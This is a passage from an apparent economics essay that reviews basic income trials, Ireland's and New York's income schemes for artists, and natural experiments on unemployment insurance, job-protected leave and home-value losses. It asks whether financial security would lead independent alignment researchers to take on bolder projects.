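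Bohmann and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between the countries. The American households had three members on average, so recipients probably shared the money and had less freedom in how to spend it. The Americans were also poorer, and Germany's health insurance and welfare system already covered some of the needs that the Americans spent their payments on. Each explanation is plausible, but the trials differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which one matters.

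Savings could explain much of the difference between the American and German results. American recipients spent nearly all of the money as it arrived, and their net worth barely changed. German recipients reported saving €447 a month more than the control group, over a third of the payment. Over three years that would come to about €16,000, enough to replace the basic income for another thirteen months. A researcher who saved at that rate could begin a slow project in the last year of a scheme without needing new funding as soon as the payments stopped. Saving this much would not be possible if the payment only just covered living costs.

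Both trials also give some support to the prediction that people return to their earlier behaviour as a guarantee runs out. American recipients took more steps to find work in the final year, and the employment gap between them and the control group began to narrow. In Germany, the small fall in earnings was largest between months 7 and 24. The pattern is too weak to be certain of. If researchers behaved similarly, though, a three-year income would change their choices for only about eighteen months, which is too short for many of the projects that a longer guarantee is supposed to allow.

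### Twelve years, two years or a single payment in Kenya

The Kenyan trial varied how long payments were promised to last. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor people by mobile phone, and a team of economists randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. In the first group, every adult was to receive about $0.75 a day for twelve years. In the second, adults received the same daily amount for two years, and in the third they received about $500 at once, worth roughly as much as the two years of payments. The remaining villages received nothing.

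In *Universal Basic Income* (2023), Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues compared the villages after about two years. By then, people promised twelve years of payments and people promised two had received the same amount of money, so they differed only in what they expected to receive. Those promised twelve years had started more businesses outside farming and were earning more from them. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects. People did not work less overall, but many moved from working for others to working for themselves.

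This is the best evidence in any of the trials that a long guarantee leads people to do things a short one doesn't. It fits Manso's argument that a longer horizon makes untried methods more worthwhile. But the twelve-year promise was also worth about six times as much money as the two-year one, so its recipients were richer as well as more secure. To isolate the effect of length, a trial would have to offer some people small payments for many years and others larger payments for a few years, with the same total.

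The single payment increased business activity at least as much as the twelve-year promise, although it offered no continuing security. Both groups had a way to get a large sum, which the two-year group largely lacked. People with the twelve-year promise could pay into savings clubs, whose members contribute regularly and take turns receiving the whole pot. For a business that needs stock or a machine, the starting sum may matter more than the security. A researcher who needs expensive computing is in a similar position, while one who works with pen and paper has less use for a large payment in advance.

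An earlier paper by the same team, *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (2020), bears more directly on risk. Before the pandemic, recipients had gained income by starting businesses. They lost those gains when trade collapsed, but hunger increased less among them than among people in villages without payments. The economists took this as a sign that the basic income had encouraged people to accept more variable earnings by protecting them from the worst consequences. However, everyone in a village received the money, which also gave shopkeepers more customers, so some of the new businesses may have been safer than they would have been elsewhere.

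### Small samples or small payments

Finland's trial gave most recipients little extra money. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, roughly what they would have received in basic unemployment benefit. They kept the payment if they found a job or started a business, so they could try uncertain work without losing it. Bernhard and colleagues cite the evaluation by Jouko Verho and colleagues, which found no effect on employment. This suggests that letting people keep their benefit is not enough to get them to try uncertain work when they have little else to fall back on. However, employment figures don't show whether anyone tried something riskier.

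The American trial had 1,000 recipients and a control group of 2,000, which was enough for the researchers to rule out an increase in start-ups of more than 2.6 percentage points. A small sample alone therefore does not explain the lack of a clear effect. An increase of 2.6 points would still mean 26 more people in every thousand starting a business, which might please a funder who hopes for a few exceptional successes but would disappoint one who expects most recipients to change course.

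The German trial, by contrast, could easily have missed a moderate effect, as could many of the smaller American ones. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found 30 randomised American trials with published results on employment, of which only four had at least 500 recipients. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report*, concluded that American schemes lasting nine months to three years provide little evidence that cash leads people to create valuable businesses or go back to school. Trials too small to detect a change can't establish that there was none, but if large changes were common, some would probably have shown up.

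The size of the payments explains part of the result. If a failed business cut an American household's income from $29,900 to $10,000, the loss under the logarithmic utility used earlier would be ln(29,900/10,000) = 1.10. An extra $12,000 a year, paid whether or not the business failed, would reduce the loss to ln(41,900/22,000) = 0.64, or by about 40%. This is consistent with the finding that recipients became more willing to take financial risks. Yet hardly any more of them started a business. Something other than the fear of losing income must have held most of them back, most likely a lack of capital or no wish to run a company.

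For the researcher in the earlier example, who earns $60,000 if a funder renews the grant and $15,000 if not, an extra $12,000 a year would lower the penalty for choosing a bold project from 0.55 to 0.4 × ln(72,000/27,000) = 0.39. That is a reduction of about 30%, compared with 70% for the $40,000 floor. Few people could have lived on the trial payments alone, so the trials provide little evidence about an income large enough to let someone do research full-time. A null result at $1,000 a month is weak evidence against a scheme that pays three times as much.

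### How a business differs from a research project

The trials may understate the effect of a secure income on researchers in one respect, because they counted people as having taken a risk only if they did something demanding, such as starting a business. To do that, someone with an ordinary job has to leave it, reduce their hours or give up their evenings, and has to find customers. An independent researcher has already left ordinary employment and, if their income is secure, can move from a safe project to a bold one in an afternoon without anyone's permission. A change of attitude too weak to lead someone to start a company might still change what a researcher works on.

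In other respects the trials may overstate the effect. Business owners have a stronger personal reason to use their new freedom, because they keep the profits if they succeed, while most of the benefit of successful research goes to others. The American recipients also had little financial security to begin with. Many independent researchers could find a well-paid job if their work failed, so a secure income may do less to reduce their fear of failure.

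The number of new businesses is also a poor measure of originality. Someone who starts a vending machine business risks losing money on an idea that thousands of people have already tried. Even a large rise in start-ups would mostly have shown a greater willingness to bear financial risk rather than greater inventiveness. Ireland's basic income for artists partly avoids this problem because artists choose their own projects and many of them try to make something new.

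The evidence on effort applies more easily to researchers. The American recipients worked about 5% less, and the German ones reported working 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. If a researcher on a 40-hour week also worked about 5% less, they would work about 38 hours, and the funder would lose roughly two months of work over three years. If the guarantee saved the researcher six weeks of grant applications each year, that would more than offset the loss.

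## Income schemes for artists

Artists resemble independent researchers more closely than most people in the basic income trials do. Many of them live on short grants and side jobs, and a year's work may come to nothing. Ireland has tested a secure income on them by lottery. From August 2022 to February 2026, its Basic Income for the Arts paid 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week, or about €17,000 a year. (The sum is weekly, although Sanders and Piggott (2026), in *What happens when you give artists free money?*, a commentary from King's College London, give it as monthly.)

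### A lottery with few conditions

The Irish culture department ran the pilot as a randomised trial, which its researchers Feldkircher and O'Donnell (2024) describe in *Basic Income for the Arts Impact Assessment (First year)*. Applicants had to show that they were active in the arts, for example by proving that they belonged to a professional body, earned money from their art, had taken part in an exhibition or had had two grant applications rejected. Nobody judged how good their work was. The department randomly chose 2,000 recipients and a control group of about 1,000 from the 8,206 eligible applicants. It paid members of the control group €650 a year for completing two long surveys.

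Unlike the Howard Hughes scheme for biomedical scientists, the Irish pilot provided little besides the income. Recipients got no separate budget, and they got no public title because participation was anonymous unless they chose to disclose it. The scheme did not review their work, though others still judged them when they applied for grants or auditioned for parts. The payment did carry a little prestige. *Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland* (Dagg, 2025) reports that many recipients said it made them feel like legitimate artists, even though they were chosen at random.

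The draw itself was fair, but many artists refused a place in the control group. Only 27 people turned down the income, while 408 turned down the surveys without it, roughly 29% of those the department asked. The two groups therefore differed somewhat from the start. To correct for this, Feldkircher and O'Donnell compared how much each group changed. Recipients' working time outside the arts fell from 8.4 to 6.4 hours a week in the first year, while the control group's rose from 9.6 to 10.3. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

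(6.4 − 8.4) − (10.3 − 9.6) = −2.7 hours a week

This method assumes that without the payment both groups would have changed by the same amount. It also needs a first survey that the scheme hasn't influenced, but artists filled in the department's first survey after learning which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. After a year, 62% of recipients and about 74% of the control group had recently felt depressed or downhearted, a gap of 12 percentage points. The estimated effect was only 6 points, so the other 6 must already have been there in the first survey. Learning that they would be paid may have cheered the recipients up, in which case the method understates the effect, or the control group may have been unhappier for other reasons. The first survey showed no such gap in anxiety.

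A larger worry is that nearly all the results are self-reported. Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge that participants may have given answers that would help the scheme continue. Recipients had a reason to look productive, and members of the control group, who might benefit from a later scheme, had a reason to stress their difficulties. Both biases would make the payment look more effective than it was. Dropouts, however, can't explain much of the measured effect, because more than 96% of each group was still taking part after a year.

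### More time on art and more finished work

The table compares the first-year estimates with the two-year estimates. Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) and Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success* summarise the two-year estimates. Each figure is the estimated difference the payment made.

| Outcome | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on own creative practice | almost +8 | +11 |
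| Hours a week making work (part of the above) | +3.5 | +5.3 |
| Hours a week on research and experimentation (part of the above) | more than +2 | +2.9 |
| Hours a week working outside the arts | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| Share who finished a new work in the last six months | +7.7 points | +14 points |
| Pieces finished in the last six months | +3.6 | +3.9 |
| Monthly spending on own practice | +€550 | +€250 |
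| Share who had felt depressed or downhearted | −6 points | −15 points |
| Share who had felt anxious | −8 points | −16 points |

If the figures are taken at face value, recipients worked about 7.5 hours a week more in total, whereas those in the large American trial worked 1.4 hours less. This increase is the opposite of the idleness that Holmström's model predicts for unsupervised people on a flat income. The obvious explanation is that the artists already wanted to do the work but lacked the time. Independent researchers who gave up better-paid jobs to study alignment are probably similar, so a funder has less reason to fear idleness than the general trials suggest.

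In the first year, recipients gained almost eight hours a week of creative practice and one of leisure, but gave up only 2.7 hours of work outside the arts. Feldkircher and O'Donnell found no change in time spent on sleep, housework, caring or exercise, which leaves about six hours a week unexplained. Some of those hours may have come from paid arts work that artists didn't count as their own practice. One composer told Dagg about cutting back on wedding gigs and school teaching to write original music. Recipients may also have overstated their gains. But even if the true two-year gain were half the reported one, it would still exceed the time they gave up outside the arts.

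Part of the gain in hours comes from artists who would otherwise have stopped working in the arts. In the control group, the share who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% over two years, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. The scheme raised the share who had done any arts work by an estimated 6 percentage points. If an active artist spends 35 hours a week on their practice, keeping an extra 6% of recipients active adds about two hours to the weekly average. A scheme for researchers might likewise help partly by keeping people in the field, whatever they work on.

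Recipients also finished more pieces, but a piece may be a song, a drawing or a novel, so the count is a poor measure of ambition. An artist who moved from small commissions to one large, uncertain project would finish fewer pieces. The rise suggests that most recipients did not spend two years on a single risky project, and it fits the prediction that people with more free time produce more of the kind of work they already make.

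According to the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts*, a press release on the two-year results, recipients were no more or less likely than the control group to apply for arts funding, take up a residency or work without pay, and they were paid the same for commissions. Artists kept applying for grants, probably because €17,000 a year doesn't pay for a film or an exhibition. Researchers who need computing power or assistants would presumably keep applying too.

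The Irish payment's effect on mood grew between the first and second years, whereas in the American trial the relief from stress had faded by the second year. This may be because the Irish payment was larger and Irish artists had unusually insecure incomes to begin with. Even with the payment, almost 30% of recipients could not afford two or more basic items from a standard list of eleven after two years, compared with 15.7% of the general population. Dagg found that most recipients combined the payment with other income, and that those who relied mainly on it were still struggling.

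### Earnings and the return of €1.39

Baker (2026) notes in *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* that the government had still not published a final report on the pilot by early December 2026. The latest earnings figures come from a cost-benefit analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics, summarised in the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. On average, recipients earned over €500 a month more from art and about €280 less from other work, and received €100 less in welfare payments. Sanders and Piggott calculate that this left them about €120 a month better off, before counting the basic income itself.

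The gain may be smaller than that. The same press release gives yearly totals for 2023 to 2025, which add up to €21.8 million in extra arts earnings and €19.2 million in lost earnings from other work. Spread over 2,000 people and 36 months, the extra arts earnings are about €300 a month, not €500, and the net gain in earnings is about €36 a month. Recipients do not seem to have become much poorer by turning to their own work, but a researcher who left contract programming for unpaid theory probably would.

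Alma Economics also estimated that each euro of public money brought society €1.39 in benefits. Total benefits were €100.4 million, and the net cost, after extra tax revenue and lower welfare spending, was about €72 million. Almost €80 million of the benefits is a monetary value the analysts put on the recipients' improved wellbeing. Another €16.9 million is the value to audiences, based on what people say they would pay to take part in cultural events. The remaining €3.5 million is extra earnings and tax. Without the wellbeing gains, the return would be €0.28 per euro.

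The figure of €1.39 would have been nearly the same if every recipient had kept making the same kind of art as before but been happier. This is not an argument against the scheme, because wellbeing is a benefit. But a work that few people noticed at first and that changed its art form twenty years later would add almost nothing to the audience figure. An income for alignment researchers could likewise score as excellent value in this kind of analysis even if none of them had discovered anything.

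### The permanent scheme

In October 2025, the Irish government announced that it would make the programme permanent. The new scheme again pays €325 a week to 2,000 artists whom the department picks at random from eligible applicants. After three years their payments stop and a different 2,000 artists take their place, so each artist knows from the start when the money will end. If people return to safer work as a guarantee runs out, each group will do so towards the end of its three years.

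The scheme has started slowly. More than 10,000 people applied by the deadline in May 2026, but Loughlin (2026) reports in *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’* that only 780 applicants had been told they were successful by mid-October, and about 450 more in November. The department is holding back the remaining places until it settles appeals from applicants it judged ineligible. Until then, several hundred artists who will eventually get the income cannot plan around it.

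The new scheme will also be less private. Under EU rules, recipients' personal identification numbers will be publicly available, according to The Irish Times' *Artists fear data protection risk due to new rules* (2026). The department had kept the pilot anonymous partly so that recipients would not get better or worse treatment when competing for jobs and grants. If funders and employers can find out who receives the income, some of its effects may come from how they treat recipients instead of from the money. This will make the effect of security harder for future evaluators to isolate than it was in the pilot.

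### Payments by need in New York

Nearly half of respondents to an Irish public consultation thought the payments should depend on need, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025). Creatives Rebuild New York, a programme in New York State, paid 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months and chose them for financial need rather than artistic merit.

Researchers at Indiana University used the programme to test the economist David Throsby's idea that artists, unlike other workers, will choose creative work over higher earnings once they can afford to. *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work-Preference Labor Supply Model* (2026) compares recipients with unselected applicants matched on recorded characteristics. Recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on arts work and 2.4 fewer on other work. Both changes were in the same direction as in Ireland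 but smaller, and total working time rose here too.

The effect on earnings is less certain. From Common Ground's *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month* reports that recipients' total earnings from work were about $11,600 a year lower, nearly as much as the $12,000 they received. The researchers were not confident that the payments caused the fall, because artists' incomes vary so much from year to year.

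Throsby's idea in its simplest form predicts almost exactly this fall in earnings, but a much larger change in hours. Suppose an artist works 2,000 hours a year, earns $25 an hour in an ordinary job and $10 an hour from art, needs $35,000 to live on, and wants as much time for art as possible. Without help, the artist has to spend 1,000 hours in the ordinary job. With $12,000 a year, 200 hours are enough. Earnings fall by the full $12,000, and the artist gains 800 hours a year for art, or about 15 a week. The New York artists gave up only 2.4 hours of other work a week, or 125 a year. Those hours would have had to pay $93 each to explain the whole $11,600 fall. Either the artists also moved to art that paid less, which might be a sign of more adventurous work, or much of the estimated fall is noise.

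The programme favoured people in need, so recipients probably earned less than the other applicants even before the first payment. If the application forms missed some of that hardship, its effect on earnings would be mistaken for an effect of the money. The Irish scheme avoids this problem because it chose recipients by lottery, which is a reason to trust its earnings results more.

A second study, from Washington University in St. Louis, found no reduction in other sources of income. WashU Brown School's *Guaranteed income improved artists' finances, innovation* reports that the payments increased artists' motivation, productivity and time for art, as well as their satisfaction with the quality and impact of their work. Stephen Roll, one of the researchers, cautioned that the findings reflect conditions in New York and the design of this programme. NASAA, the association of American state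 arts agencies, cites the programme's own impact study, which found a 19% increase in hours of arts work. This would match the Indiana figure if artists had previously spent about 20 hours a week on such work. Artists can be satisfied with either daring or conventional work, so the finding on satisfaction does little to settle whether the payments led them to take more risks.

Creatives Rebuild New York also ran a programme that employed artists at $65,000 a year for two years to work with community organisations. In a survey for the Rockefeller Institute's *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts*, 91% of the artists who answered said that the salary made them feel financially secure, and 86% said that it covered their basic needs. The Rockefeller Institute adds that evaluations of artists' income schemes in Ireland and Finland found that financial stability improved wellbeing. The salary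 was much closer to what a full-time researcher would need than either of the smaller payments, but it came with a job and a partner organisation, so any effects on the artists' work may not have come from financial security.

### What the artists said about risk and failure

In theory, the Irish payment should have removed much of the fear of failure. An artist might earn €25,000 in a year if a project succeeded and €8,000 if it failed. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, and ignoring tax, the loss of utility from failure is ln(25/8) = 1.14. Adding the €17,000 payment to both incomes lowers that loss by 54%, to ln(42/25) = 0.52, compared with a reduction of about 40% for the American household in the previous section. If fear for their income had been holding artists back, some of them should have noticed that fear easing.

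Many said that they had. Dagg interviewed 52 recipients, apparently in the late summer and autumn of 2024, two years into the pilot. She concludes that the payment gave them the freedom to fail without endangering their livelihoods, and that this made their work more diverse and innovative. A film-maker in late middle age described feeling less afraid of other people's judgement and called failure "the building blocks to art". A dancer moved a piece from the theatre to a community hall, and said that the risk used to be frightening but was now exciting.

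A young musician gave the most concrete example of a failure that the income made bearable. She had paid somebody to mix the songs for a short record and did not like the result. Because she had savings, she could pay a second person to mix them again and still cover her living costs. She said the loss would have been colossal if she had only had enough money for one attempt. The income cushioned the failure, as the theory describes, but it is less clear that it changed the project, because hiring a sound engineer is a normal part of making a record and she may well have hired the first one without the payment.

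The accounts of artists who stopped repeating themselves come closer to exploration. One visual artist had spent most of their working time making new versions of whatever was selling well, such as cushions made from existing prints. With the payment, they could try new techniques and designs without feeling that they were losing a day's work. In Manso's terms, the artist had been exploiting a known method because trying a new one meant losing sales, and the payment made up for that loss. Such a change can be modest. An artist who had begun making jewellery from painted watercolour paper said the technique was not brand new, only "new to me".

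Other recipients said the income freed them from funders' timetables. A theatre actor who had moved into writing won a grant that allowed eight days for a script that took three months. A dancer rented a studio with her own money so that she could practise regularly. Previously, she had studio time only when a project grant included it. Both resemble a researcher whose grant pays for writing up a result but not for the months of finding out whether there is one. The income let these artists do the slow work properly, and uncertain projects tend to involve more of it.

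The approaching end of the scheme could instead discourage risk-taking. One writer told Dagg of trying to finish as much as possible while the money lasted, because what would come afterwards was frightening. The writer was producing something every day and had secured another book deal, but someone rushing to finish work before the money ends has little reason to begin a book that may fail. The musician Rodney Owl told Big Issue that the payment had allowed him to "take risks", and that he had released two albums and two shorter records in three years. Before that, he had been playing in pub bands and taking every job on offer. He was clearly doing more of his own music, but the number of records doesn't show how unusual the music was.

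There are several reasons not to generalise from the interviews. Dagg invited all 2,000 recipients, and 295 (about 15%) volunteered. People whose two years had gone well were probably more willing to talk about them. Dagg selected 80 of the volunteers to cover a range of art forms and backgrounds, which does not make the group representative, and 52 agreed to an interview. The interviewer asked directly whether the payment had allowed them to take more creative risks or experiment with new ideas, and few artists would want to say no after receiving €34,000. The government had also not yet decided whether to continue the scheme, and many of the artists hoped it would.

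Most importantly, Dagg interviewed nobody in the control group, so the interviews cannot show whether artists without the payment did the same things. Several recipients talked about residencies that the money had made possible, and a visual artist who spent four months in the United Kingdom said she could not have gone without it. She may be right about her own case, but the trial found no effect on residencies, because artists without the payment took them up about as often. The same could be true of creative risks, since artists without a basic income also try new techniques and sometimes fail.

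The only result of the lottery that bears on exploration is the extra 2.9 hours a week of research and experimentation, about a quarter of the total increase in creative work. An artist who already spent 8 hours of a 30-hour week on research would add 2.9 hours by working 11 hours longer in the same proportions, without becoming more inclined to explore. The hours also include reading, sketching and looking things up for conventional projects. They probably gave many artists more chances to come across a new idea, but the surveys did not measure whether those artists then risked a year's work on one.

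## Natural experiments with unemployment insurance, job-protected leave and home values

The evidence from the Irish and New York artists was mostly their own accounts of their work. Company registers, tax returns and patents are more independent evidence of what people attempt. Economists have used them to study what happens when a law or a market changes how much people lose if they fail. Most of the people in these studies were starting ordinary businesses, but one study followed inventors in company laboratories, whose work is much closer to research.

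### Keeping unemployment benefits while starting a firm

Until 2001, unemployed people in France lost their benefits if they started a business, and did not get them back if it failed. Unions and employers agreed on new rules that took effect in July 2001 and became widely known during 2002. Under these rules, the unemployment agency topped up a founder's business income to the level of the benefits, and founders whose business failed kept their remaining rights to benefits for up to three years. Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* that anybody certain to earn more than the benefits gained nothing from the reform, so it helped only people who might fail.

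Suppose the benefits are €1,200 a month and a business is equally likely to bring in €2,000 or €600. Under the old rules, the founder's expected income was €1,300, but with the logarithmic utility used earlier, the gamble was worth the same as a certain €1,095, so it was better to stay unemployed. Under the new rules, the worse outcome is €1,200, and the gamble is worth the same as a certain €1,549.

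Because the rules changed for the whole country at once, Hombert and colleagues compared industries. Unemployed founders tend to set up as sole proprietors, so the reform should have mattered most in industries where sole proprietors were already common among new firms, such as taxi driving, and least where they were rare, such as film production. The number of new firms grew by 14 percentage points more in the most exposed quarter of industries than in the least exposed quarter. By a rougher estimate, the number of firms started by unemployed people rose from about 5,700 a month in 2002 to 9,000 in 2006, an increase of nearly 60%.

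That increase is large relative to the number of founders but small relative to the number of unemployed people. It comes to about 40,000 extra firms a year in a country with over two million unemployed people, or fewer than two firms for every 100 of them. In a trial with 2,000 recipients, such as Finland's, the same effect would produce fewer than 40 extra founders a year.

A funder might worry that a safety net attracts people with weaker ideas. In the model Hombert and colleagues use, how much weaker the new founders are depends on how much potential founders differ in ability. If they differ greatly, insurance attracts only a few more people, who are much worse than the existing founders. If they are similar, it attracts many more people, who are nearly as good. The French data fit the second case. The new firms started smaller, but they survived and grew about as well as earlier ones,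 and their founders were just as well educated.

Few of these firms were original, however. The industries that contributed most to the increase included masonry, electrical work, plumbing, business consulting and estate agency. Employment at small existing firms fell by 2.6 percentage points, which offset most of the new jobs. But the new firms produced about €7,000 more per worker each year than the shrinking firms.

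### A year's leave with a job to return to

An employee who is thinking of starting a business may worry more about never getting an equally good job again than about a few months of low income. Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016), in *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, studied a Canadian reform that reduced this risk for new mothers. Those who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 could take a year off and return to their old job, while those who gave birth even a day earlier had only about 30 weeks in the average province.

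Parents of children born just before and just after such a cutoff should be alike except for the rule that applies to them. Economists call a comparison of two such groups a regression discontinuity. Gottlieb and colleagues checked whether people who had their first child within 60 days of the cutoff, or within 30 in some analyses, were self-employed at the 2006 census. They subtracted any difference among fathers, who rarely took the leave, from the difference among mothers, in case something else had changed at the end of the year.

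The longer leave raised self-employment among mothers by 1.9 percentage points. Only 4.2% of the mothers in the sample were self-employed, so this is an increase of about 45%, with a plausible range from 11% to 80%. Births did not jump at the cutoff, which suggests that parents had not timed them to qualify. The effect was larger in provinces that had lengthened the leave more. An effect of 1.9 points is compatible with the results of the large American basic income trial, which could rule out only increases above 2.6 points.

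Self-employment rose in industries where many new firms fail within five years, but not in safer ones. It also rose mainly in industries where a mother could start a business and test her idea without much capital, and among women from industries where people who leave to start a business and then return take the largest pay cuts. In tax records, the effect peaked in 2003 and then shrank somewhat, presumably because some of the businesses failed. Using leave to test a risky business idea is close to what Manso calls exploration.

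In the 2006 census, more mothers had incorporated a firm, hired employees and earned above the median for the self-employed. The reform had no significant effect on smaller businesses, but many short-lived ones could have closed before then.

The reform also extended mothers' partial pay from 25 to 50 weeks, at 55% of their wages up to 413 Canadian dollars a week. Quebec helps separate the effects of the two changes, because mothers there already had 70 weeks of job protection and gained only the longer pay. Gottlieb and colleagues found no significant effect in Quebec. They conclude that longer pay is not enough on its own, but acknowledge that job protection might not work without any pay either. One province provides limited data, and mothers there who wanted to try starting a business could already do so under the older guarantee.

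A guaranteed income for researchers is more like the longer pay than the protected job, because it covers living costs during the attempt but doesn't provide a job to return to. Someone who leaves a company to work independently on alignment for three years may worry most about what happens when the three years end. An employer who kept the job open would reduce that fear more directly. Sweden requires employers to allow up to six months' leave for starting a business.

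### Protection from dismissal

Laws against unfair dismissal make a job itself more secure. American states adopted them in different years, so *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2014) compared states with such laws to states that did not yet have them. It found that the laws led to more innovation and more new firms, especially laws that forbid employers to act in bad faith.

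Their explanation is that the law protects the reward for success, which has little to do with the fear of failure. Suppose a company promises an engineer a tenth of the profits from an invention, and the invention earns $1 million. The company could save $100,000 by dismissing the engineer before paying. Engineers who expect this have less reason to attempt the invention. Economists call this problem hold-up, and a law against bad-faith dismissal reduces it. In the terms used earlier, such a law raises *b*, the researcher's positive reason for choosing the bold project, whereas an income floor lowers the penalty for choosing it.

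The same economists found a similar pattern across countries. *Labor Laws and Innovation* (Acharya and colleagues, 2013) reports that stricter dismissal laws encouraged innovation, while other kinds of labour law did not. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also titled *Labor Laws and Innovation*, also gives an explanation closer to income security, in which strong protection has an "insurance effect" that leads employees to put more into innovative projects relative to routine ones. The two explanations are compatible, but only the insurance effect would carry over to an independent researcher, who has no employer to withhold a bonus. The laws also protect a position with colleagues and equipment, as well as the salary.

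### Inventors whose homes lost value

American house prices fell much further in some neighbourhoods than in others during the 2008 financial crisis. Two engineers in the same laboratory could therefore lose very different amounts of money for reasons unrelated to their work. In *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?*, Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend (2021) used this difference to study how personal finances affect invention, linking inventors' patents to their housing transaction records.

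The inventors being compared worked for the same firm and lived in the same metropolitan area. If the firm cut its research budget or the local economy collapsed, that affected both the inventors who lost a lot of home value and those who lost little, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them. The comparison still assumes that the inventors in the worst-hit neighbourhoods were not already about to become less productive. That assumption could fail because people choose where to live, and those who had just bought in a fast-growing suburb may have been younger or had fewer savings than colleagues in an older part of town.

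Inventors who lost more housing wealth obtained fewer patents, received fewer citations to those patents, and created less economic value for their firms. A working-paper version of the study found that the decline was greatest for high-impact, complex or exploratory projects. The decline was not simply the result of inventors moving to less innovative firms or positions. Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect among people at greater risk of financial distress. *Does Economic Insecurity Affect Employee Innovation?* (2017), an earlier draft, reports a larger effect among employees with few other job opportunities.

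Debt can turn a moderate fall in house prices into a large loss of security. An inventor with a $500,000 house and a $350,000 mortgage has $150,000 in home equity, enough to cover two years without a salary if the inventor spends $75,000 a year. If the house loses 20% of its value, the equity shrinks to $50,000, which covers eight months. For a colleague with the same house and spending but a $200,000 mortgage, the same fall reduces that time from four years to two years and eight months. Both lose $100,000, but only the first would be in trouble soon after losing a job.

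The 2017 draft concluded that inventors who had lost housing wealth pursued "less risky and less innovative projects", while the published paper describes the result as lower productivity. These could be two different reactions. An inventor who fears dismissal may choose a safe project to have something to show. Another may keep the same ambitious project but do it worse because of sleepless nights, calls from the bank or a second job.

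The second reaction could also reduce exploratory work more than routine work. Suppose a routine project takes one difficult step and a complex one takes four, and worry lowers the chance of completing each step from 90% to 80%. The success rate of routine projects then falls from 90% to 80%, a relative drop of 11%, while the success rate of complex projects falls from 66% to 41%, a relative drop of 38%. The inventor's patents would look more cautious even though the inventor had chosen the same projects as before.

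The stronger effect among people with few other job opportunities fits fear of dismissal slightly better, since they would suffer most from losing their jobs, but they also had more to worry about, which could also explain the effect. Patents can't settle which explanation is right, because a shift towards safer projects would show up most clearly as fewer failures, which patents rarely record. Records of the projects that inventors proposed and abandoned would be much more informative.

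Even so, this is the best evidence that personal finances affect the originality of technical work. It is stronger than an artist's recollection of feeling freer or a rise in the number of plumbing businesses, because it measures the actual inventions of skilled people whose finances changed for reasons outside their work. The evidence is firmer that financial trouble reduces ambitious work than that it leads people to choose less ambitious projects.

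These inventors were still receiving salaries, so regular pay did not fully protect their work when their savings disappeared. A research income that only just covers the rent might likewise leave someone with debts or dependants too worried to do difficult work. Unlike company inventors, independent researchers have nobody to assign their projects, so private worries could affect their choice of project more. However, someone who rents a room and owes nothing may have fewer such worries.

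### Losing security and gaining it

A funder wants to know what happens when people gain security, and the inventors lost it. The two effects need not be equal and opposite. In the earlier example, a researcher earns $60,000 if a grant is renewed, and bold work lowers the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. The penalty for choosing the bold project depends on what the researcher would earn without the grant:

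| Income without the grant | Penalty for the bold project |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0.55 |
| $30,000 | 0.28 |
| $45,000 | 0.12 |

For somebody who starts at $30,000, losing $15,000 raises the penalty by 0.28 and gaining $15,000 lowers it by only 0.16, so the loss has about 1.7 times the effect of the gain. But for a researcher who starts at $15,000, gaining $15,000 lowers the penalty by 0.28, which exactly reverses the loss. On this model, a secure income could have a benefit as large as the harm from the housing crash if it goes to people who have little to fall back on.

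There are other reasons to expect a smaller effect from a gain than from a loss. People usually feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). They may also get used to a payment, as the American basic income recipients apparently did when their relief from stress faded, whereas a mortgage larger than the value of the house remains a problem. A loss can also halt an exploratory project already under way, while a gain helps only someone who has a promising project to start.

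The French and Canadian reforms gave people more security and led more of them to start businesses. Rising house prices seem to have a similar effect. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a study by Martin Schmalz, David Sraer and David Thesmar in which a 36% rise in house prices made people 24% more likely to start a business. However, owners can borrow against a more valuable house, so the rise may have helped by providing capital rather than security. The evidence on gains in security is also about starting businesses, while the evidence on losses is about inventing things. Following inventors whose homes rose in value would be a fairer test of whether security makes technical work more exploratory.

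### Scholars from poorer homes

In *Climbing the Ivory Tower*, Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues (2024) found that American academics from poorer backgrounds introduced more novel scientific concepts than their colleagues. They published as much on average, but they were more likely to publish nothing and also more likely to have outstanding records. Abramitzky and colleagues therefore call them "riskier hires". This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if family money, which can provide security for a whole career, made academics bolder.

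Such a wide spread of results may be a sign of bold bets. These scholars also received fewer citations, Nobel Prize nominations and awards, so judging them by citations would understate their originality.

Selection could produce this pattern even if poverty made every individual more cautious. People from poorer homes were severely underrepresented in American universities for seven decades, so those who became academics were unusual. Imagine 1,000 able graduates from each background, of whom 300 are bold and 700 cautious. Suppose that 20% of those from richer homes enter academia whatever their temperament, giving 60 bold academics and 140 cautious ones. Graduates from poorer homes have no family money to rely on, so only 10% of the bold and 2% of the cautious enter, giving 30 and 14. Bold people then make up 30% of the academics from richer homes and 68% of those from poorer ones, although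 the two groups of graduates had the same mix of temperaments.

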